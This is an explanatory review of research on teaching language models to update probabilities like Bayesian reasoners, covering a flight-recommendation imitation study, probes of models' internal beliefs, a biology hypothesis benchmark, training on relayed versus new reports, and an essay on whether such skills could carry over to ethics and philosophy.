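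### Copying an ideal reasoner

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) used a flight-booking game to train models to weigh evidence. In each of five rounds, the model sees the departure time, duration, number of stops and price of three flights and recommends one to a simulated user, who then reveals which flight they prefer. Users differ in how much they like high or low values of each feature, giving 624 possible sets of preferences.

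The Bayesian Assistant, the program that the model learns to copy, starts by treating all 624 sets of preferences as equally likely. A simulated user always picks the flight that suits them best, so each choice rules out every set of preferences that would have led to a different flight. Suppose the first choice leaves 200 sets. The program then recommends whichever of the next three flights has the highest average value across those 200. If the user picks another flight, and that flight is best under only 60 of the 200 sets, those 60 remain.

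After each round, Qiu and colleagues tested the recommendations on 100 new sets of flights. The Bayesian Assistant matched the user's choice 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five, compared with 33% for random guessing. Most untrained models hardly improved from the first round to the last. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 51% and human volunteers 47%. Gemma 2 9B did no better when it was prompted to reason step by step or given 30 rounds instead of five.

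According to Google Research's summary of the work, *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, untrained models often use shortcuts such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. The users in this test are as likely to favour expensive flights as cheap ones, so the low scores partly reflect an unusual set of customers. The lack of improvement over five rounds is better evidence that the models fail to update.

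Qiu and colleagues then trained three small models on two versions of a set of 6,240 conversations. In one version, the assistant always recommended the flight that the user went on to choose. In the other, it recommended the Bayesian Assistant's guess, which was wrong about 40% of the time. The table shows the share of correct recommendations after five rounds.

| | Untrained | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
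|---|---|---|---|
| Flights: Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Flights: Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Flights: Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |
| Hotels: Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Hotels: Llama 3 8B | 41% | 56% | 65% |
| Hotels: Qwen 2.5 7B | 36% | 48% | 59% |
| Web shopping: Gemma 2 9B | 54% | 61% | 73% |
| Web shopping: Llama 3 8B | 59% | 63% | 70% |
| Web shopping: Qwen 2.5 7B | 43% | 66% | 69% |

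Bayesian guesses teach a model better than correct answers do, even though some of the guesses are wrong. A likely reason is that the correct answer in an early round depends on preferences the model can't know yet, so two nearly identical conversations can have different answers. The Bayesian guess depends only on what the conversation has already revealed, so a model can learn to work it out. Errors alone don't help. When Qiu and colleagues replaced 40% of the correct answers with random wrong ones, Gemma reached only 45%.

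Because the models were trained by imitation, a high score on flights shows mainly that they learned to copy. Testing whether they learned to update requires other tasks. The hotel task is a mild test, because it has the same structure with four different features. Web shopping is harder, because it uses descriptions of real products and nobody could write a perfect program for it. Models trained directly on shopping scored 81% to 84%. Models trained on Bayesian guesses about flights, with no shopping data, achieved roughly half to two thirds of the improvement that direct training produced.

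The advantage of training on Bayesian guesses over training on correct answers shrank on the shopping task, from 15 points to 3 for Qwen. Much of what Qwen carried over was therefore something either kind of training could teach, such as paying attention to the user's earlier choices. All three tasks also involve making a recommendation based on what someone chose before, so they don't show whether a model trained this way would weigh medical studies or news reports any better.

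Qiu and colleagues also tested the models on choices by 500 real people. Untrained models did well from the start, because most people share predictable tastes, such as a preference for low prices, but they did not improve as they saw more choices. The trained models did improve, and even outperformed the Bayesian Assistant, probably because real people sometimes choose against their stated preferences. A program that assumes perfect consistency permanently rules out a person's true preferences after one such choice.

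Training can improve a model's recommendations much more than its descriptions of the user's preferences. Qiu and colleagues asked the models to rate the user's preferences, for example for price on a scale of 1 to 5, and calculated the recommendations those ratings implied. Gemma's implied recommendations were right 48% of the time before training and 72% after Bayesian teaching. Qwen's rose only from 34% to 36%, although its direct recommendations rose from 37% to 68%.

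### Beliefs inside the trained model

A model could match an ideal reasoner's choices without forming any beliefs about the user. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, examined the trained models from the flight experiment, mainly Gemma. They compared the models' recommendations with the Bayesian Assistant's rather than with the user's choices. The model trained on Bayesian guesses agreed with the Assistant 84% of the time, and the one trained on correct answers agreed 69%.

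Tsvilodub and colleagues fitted linear probes to predict the program's probabilities for each of the user's preferences. The probes worked on the middle and later layers of both trained models, with smaller errors for the model trained on Bayesian guesses. To find out whether the models used this information, they blended in the typical activations for a user with a particular taste, such as a liking for low prices. They then checked whether the recommendation changed when the new belief called for a change and stayed the same otherwise. The model trained on Bayesian guesses scored 0.77 on this test, while the one trained on correct answers scored 0.52, close to chance. Editing the activations at a single token and layer had no effect, so the belief seems to be spread over many tokens and layers.

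The phrase "as Bayesian as their beliefs allow" comes from another comparison, in which Tsvilodub and colleagues used a probe to extract preferences from a model's activations, then applied the program's exact calculation to those preferences to choose a flight.

| Agreement with the Bayesian Assistant | Model's own choice | Exact calculation from the model's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Bayesian guesses | 84% | 86% |
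| Trained on correct answers | 69% | 78% |

The exact calculation added only two points for the model trained on Bayesian guesses. That model already used its beliefs almost as well as possible, so its remaining errors came mainly from the beliefs themselves. The other model held information that its recommendations did not use. Better beliefs were only part of the difference between the two, since injecting the Bayesian-trained model's belief patterns into the other model raised its score on the editing test only from 0.52 to 0.61.

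In this sense, a model can be as Bayesian as its beliefs allow and still be wrong. The same is true in consistency tests, which compare a model's posterior with its own prior and likelihoods. The 86% is an estimate of what the beliefs allow, because it depends on the probe. A better probe might find more information in the activations, and the model would fall further short of what its beliefs allow. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested only flights, so their results don't show whether the same kind of belief forms when the model moves on to shopping.

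### Learning from real experiments

A model can be trained to copy an ideal program only if the problem is simple enough for someone to write that program. Igoe and colleagues trained on real outcomes instead, using their biology benchmark, EDB-Bio. Its 96,000 hypotheses cover three areas equally: how drugs change the activity of genes in cancer cells, which genes cancer cells need in order to grow, and which genetic variants are linked to which human traits.

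One hypothesis is that encorafenib, a drug for melanoma, raises the activity of the gene LINC00342 in SNU-1, a line of stomach cancer cells. The model sees six results, three of which come from unrelated drugs and cell lines. Of the others, one shows the drug lowering the gene's activity by 28% in lung cells, and another shows a 45% rise in skin cells. The hypothesis counts as true if a separate SNU-1 experiment, hidden from the model, found a statistically significant rise of more than 41%, which it did. Other hypotheses come with up to 16 results. Specialists ranked the types of evidence by relevance to the hypothesis.

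The Ibis0 models are three trained versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Two were trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 minus the squared error of the stated probability. One of these states its probability immediately, and the other reasons first. This training resembles RLCR, except that the benchmark supplies the claim, so the model can't improve its score by picking an answer that is sure to be wrong. The third version, a classifier, outputs a single number instead of text.

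The table also shows each model's Brier score after Platt scaling, the two-constant correction.

| | Brier score | AUROC | Brier score after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, no reasoning | 0.334 | 0.661 | 0.232 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 0.297 | 0.704 | 0.215 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.288 | 0.737 | 0.206 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.752 | 0.200 |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | 0.193 | 0.773 | 0.192 |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | 0.207 | 0.733 | 0.206 |
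| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 0.820 | 0.171 |

GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked hypotheses usefully but scored worse than a constant guess of 50%, partly because half the benchmark's hypotheses are true. In the source data on drugs, only about 9% of measurements were significant, so a low starting probability for a claim like the one about encorafenib is sensible in ordinary research. Opus 5 scored 0.338 on drugs but 0.202 on genetic variants, whose source is a catalogue of mostly positive findings. Telling the models to start from 50% modestly improved their calibration but worsened their ranking.

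Scaling the frontier models' predictions removes most of their disadvantage. Opus 5 then scores better than the version of Ibis0 that reasons and only slightly worse than the one that doesn't. Training improved the starting model, Qwen3, in a way that scaling could not, raising its AUROC from 0.661 to 0.773, or to 0.820 with the classifier. But much of Ibis0's advantage over the best commercial models came from a better-placed average prediction. Scaling requires known outcomes from the same area, which may not exist for a new kind of experiment.

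### The best forecaster and the best updater

The update slope is 1 when a model changes its probabilities by the right amount, and it doesn't depend on the model's starting probability. To calculate it, Igoe and colleagues sorted the changes by size and compared hypotheses that the model had initially given similar probabilities. If the hypotheses it then raised sharply turned out true more often than those it barely changed, the difference in log-odds between the two groups is the warranted change.

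Qwen3 without reasoning had a slope of 0.13, so its moves in probability were about eight times too large, measured in decibans. When it moved 10 decibans, from 50% to 91%, the outcomes justified a move to only 57%. After training, the version that states its probability immediately had a slope of 0.89, which was within the margin of error of 1. The frontier models had slopes between 0.13 and 0.89.

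This comparison leaves out steps where the stated probability did not change. Those were 68% of the steps for the Ibis0 version with the slope of 0.89, so that figure describes only about a third of its responses to evidence. For models that write their probabilities in text, the random choice of tokens also adds noise, which makes moves look larger than they should be. Qwen3's real overreaction was therefore probably less than eightfold.

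The classifier has no such noise and had the best Brier score and AUROC, but its slope was only 0.41. A model may forecast well but update badly partly because it already knows much of the answer before it sees any evidence. On genetic variants, the classifier gave the correct side an average probability of 73% from the hypothesis alone, and seeing up to 16 results raised this by only five percentage points. Nearby variants tend to be inherited together, so what the classifier had learned about one could help it with another. In 53% of the genetic test questions, the hidden result had also appeared in training as evidence for another hypothesis. Removing questions with this overlap changed the Ibis0 models' average Brier scores by at most 0.005, so the overlap explains little of their overall success.

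Small errors also matter more for updates than for forecasts. If a typical result warrants a move of 2 decibans and the model adds an unrelated error of about 2.4 decibans to each move, the slope is about 2² / (2² + 2.4²), or 0.41. But the same error only changes a forecast of 50% to 63%, which adds less than 0.02 to the expected Brier score. The classifier has more chances to make small unwarranted moves because its number changes slightly with almost every prompt, while the other versions often repeat the same round figure.

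The classifier was also less consistent. The order of a fixed set of results shouldn't affect the final belief, but the classifier had a bias of 1.01 decibans towards early evidence, the largest of the three trained versions. This is a small effect, enough to turn 50% into 56%. Igoe and colleagues also showed models a supporting and an opposing result together and compared the effect with the sum of their separate effects. The classifier was off by 4.16 decibans, enough to turn 50% into 72%. Qwen3 without reasoning was off by 7.54 decibans, and the two Ibis0 versions that write out a probability were off by less than 1. Reasoning reduced the bias towards early evidence by about half a deciban, both before and after training.

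The Ibis0 version that answers immediately also most closely matched the specialists' ranking of which results mattered. The rank correlation between the size of its moves and their ranking was 0.18 to 0.37, depending on the area, compared with 0.09 to 0.19 for the classifier. Even the higher correlations are modest, though some disagreements may come from faults in the specialists' ranking.

### Carrying the skill to another area

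To test transfer, Igoe and colleagues trained the classifier on two areas and tested it on the third. The table splits the classifier's Brier score into a calibration term (lower is better) and a resolution term (higher is better).

| Area left out | Calibration term: untrained | Trained on the other two | Trained on all three | Resolution: untrained | Trained on the other two | Trained on all three |
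|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug responses | 0.128 | 0.021 | 0.004 | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.047 |
| Genes needed for growth | 0.085 | 0.035 | 0.008 | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.086 |
| Genetic variants | 0.116 | 0.055 | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.105 |

Between 58% and 86% of the improvement in calibration carried over to the held-out areas, but almost none of the improvement in resolution did. The Brier scores in those areas were 0.254, 0.234 and 0.299, so the model beat a constant forecast of 50% in only one of them.

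The calibration may have carried over only because half the hypotheses were true in every area. If only 10% were true in a new area and the model's probabilities still averaged near 50%, they would be 40 points too high on average. The shared base rate doesn't explain the failure of resolution. Ranking hypotheses requires knowledge of which experiments bear on which claims, and training on drugs and cancer genes apparently didn't provide that knowledge for inherited traits.

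The flight experiment looks more encouraging, but its tasks require different knowledge from tasks in biology. A model that has learned to infer tastes from choices doesn't need to be taught what a price or a shirt size is. In biology, much of the skill is judging how relevant a result is, and that judgment varies by area.

### Choosing the next experiment

Someone who can predict how much a result would change their mind can choose which experiment to run. Uncertainty about a yes-or-no question is measured in bits:

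H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A yes-or-no belief held at 50% has 1 bit of entropy. An experiment equally likely to move the belief to 80% or to 20% would leave 0.72 bits, so its expected information gain is 0.28 bits.

Igoe and colleagues trained a second model to generate possible results for each experiment, used the classifier to estimate how each result would change its probabilities, and picked the experiment with the largest expected information gain. The first experiment chosen this way gained 0.155 bits on average. Asking a model directly which experiment to run gained at most 0.062 bits, and choosing at random gained 0.023. Ibis0 did no better than the other models when asked directly, so its training helped only when the model was used in an explicit calculation.

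However, the comparison favours the calculation, because it picked experiments to change the classifier's belief, and that same belief was used to measure every method's gain. The belief also overreacts to evidence, which would inflate the gains. On a second measure, the probability assigned to the correct side, the calculation needed 30% to 40% fewer experiments than random choice to reach a given level, but it was only slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5.

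### Training on where reports came from

EDB-Bio labels how each result relates to the hypothesis, but it doesn't repeat results in other people's words. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, to handle such repeats. The models answer yes-or-no questions from reports. The prompt states whether each report contains a new observation or relays an earlier one, and gives each source's record of right and wrong measurements.

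The exact answer allows for uncertainty about the source's reliability. If a source has been right c times and wrong w times, its first report has a likelihood ratio of (c + 1) / (w + 1). With 7 right and 2 wrong, that is 8/3, which moves a belief from 50% to 73%. If the same source then makes a new observation that agrees with the first, the second report has a ratio of 9/4 and raises the belief to 86%. The second ratio is a little lower because both observations depend on the same uncertain reliability. A relay of either observation has a ratio of 1, so it leaves the belief unchanged.

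In ordinary training, the model learns the correct probability for each set of reports separately. Huang and colleagues added three penalties that compare related sets. The first applies if adding only a relay changes the answer, the second if a new observation has the wrong effect after a string of relays, and the third if the order of the reports changes the answer. They tested both kinds of training on new questions, including some with longer chains of relays. The table gives the errors in decibans.

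| | Drift after eight relays | Typical error on new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary training | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, with added penalties | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| Phi-4-mini, ordinary training | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| Phi-4-mini, with added penalties | 0.5 | 1.8 |

A drift of 4.4 decibans moves a belief from 50% to 73% with no new evidence. Each relay in this test quoted the model's own previous score, so the model was in effect updating on its own output.

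A model could avoid drift by ignoring every report. To check for this, Huang and colleagues kept a report's author and finding the same and changed only whether it was described in the prompt as new or relayed. They measured how much of the correct difference between the two cases each model showed, where 1 is exact. With ordinary training, the scores were 0.03 for Qwen and 0.07 for Phi, so the models treated new and relayed reports almost alike. Adding the penalties raised the scores to 0.78 and 0.77.

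The models' probabilities for single sets of reports did not get more accurate overall, and Qwen's got slightly worse. As with the Ibis0 classifier, scoring final probabilities would have missed most of the difference in updating. Some of the gain may come from extra training, because the added penalties used 13 versions of each problem, while ordinary training used seven.

The experiment depends on someone having already traced and labelled every report correctly. Tracing was the hard part of the news study by Metales and colleagues. Training on labelled relays might still help where models recognise that sources are dependent but fail to account for it, as GPT-5.5 did with papers from one clinical trial.

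None of these methods trains a model to notice selection bias, though other work may do so. EDB-Bio's genetic evidence is itself a selected sample, since it comes from a catalogue of published associations with few negative findings, but the model is asked to forecast from that evidence, not to question it. A trainer could adapt the paired design used for relays by writing two versions of the earlier customer survey, with the same replies but different accounts of who answered. If one version said that dissatisfied customers were three times as likely to reply, and the other that both groups were equally likely, the estimated odds of satisfaction should be three times as high in the first. The trainer could penalize any other ratio.

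### Questions that nobody can check

All of this training depends on answers that someone can look up or calculate. Ethics and much of philosophy have no such answers, so any skill in them would have to come from training on other subjects. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, an essay for Forethought, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions.

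The essay describes a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman in which developers would train several superintelligent systems to reason in different ways. One might give more weight to intuition, and another might favor simple theories over ones that fit the data closely. The developers would see which system did best on questions with known answers, in subjects such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and then trust that system on questions whose answers are unknown.

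The main argument for expecting this training to work is an analogy with people. Evolution selected human minds for reproduction, not for philosophy, yet people know things they can't check, such as that the universe did not appear five minutes ago with false signs of age. If a general capacity for reasoning gave people this knowledge, a better capacity might give AI more of it. Bentham's Bulldog also lists reasons for doubt. Careful reasoning may only make beliefs consistent with each other, which doesn't help if the initial beliefs are wrong. Success in science may come mostly from finding simple theories that fit data, and moral questions may depend on starting with the right intuitions.

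The essay responds that if even this plan fails, it is hard to see how anyone could be assured of the answers. One reader of the Forethought newsletter objected that people can do more than extrapolate from a record of success. They can adjust for known differences between checkable and uncheckable questions, and they can ask whether the rules a system follows are plausible in themselves. Bentham's Bulldog suggested adding philosophical cases where people are confident of the answer. The reader replied that this leaves open how to decide which answers count as right.

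Another reader rejected the sharp line between questions that observation can settle and questions it can't. Nobody can observe a star that has moved beyond the visible universe, but well-tested physics makes it very likely that the star still exists. On this view, evidence can raise or lower the probability of a claim that no observation could settle, and a model that updates well on checkable questions could use the same skill on such claims. It would still need to judge how strongly each fact bears on the claim, an ability that failed to carry over between areas of biology.

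Bentham's Bulldog also proposes looking for agreement among systems built in different ways. Their agreement is stronger evidence the more independent they are. If they all learned from much the same human writing, they could share its mistakes.

Researchers could test part of the plan on questions that do have answers. They could choose the best way of reasoning using only mathematics and physics, apply it to forecasting, and only then look at the outcomes. If it forecast no better than the alternatives, there would be little reason to trust it on ethics. Success would be weaker evidence, because in forecasting, unlike in ethics, developers can still find out when a way of reasoning has failed.
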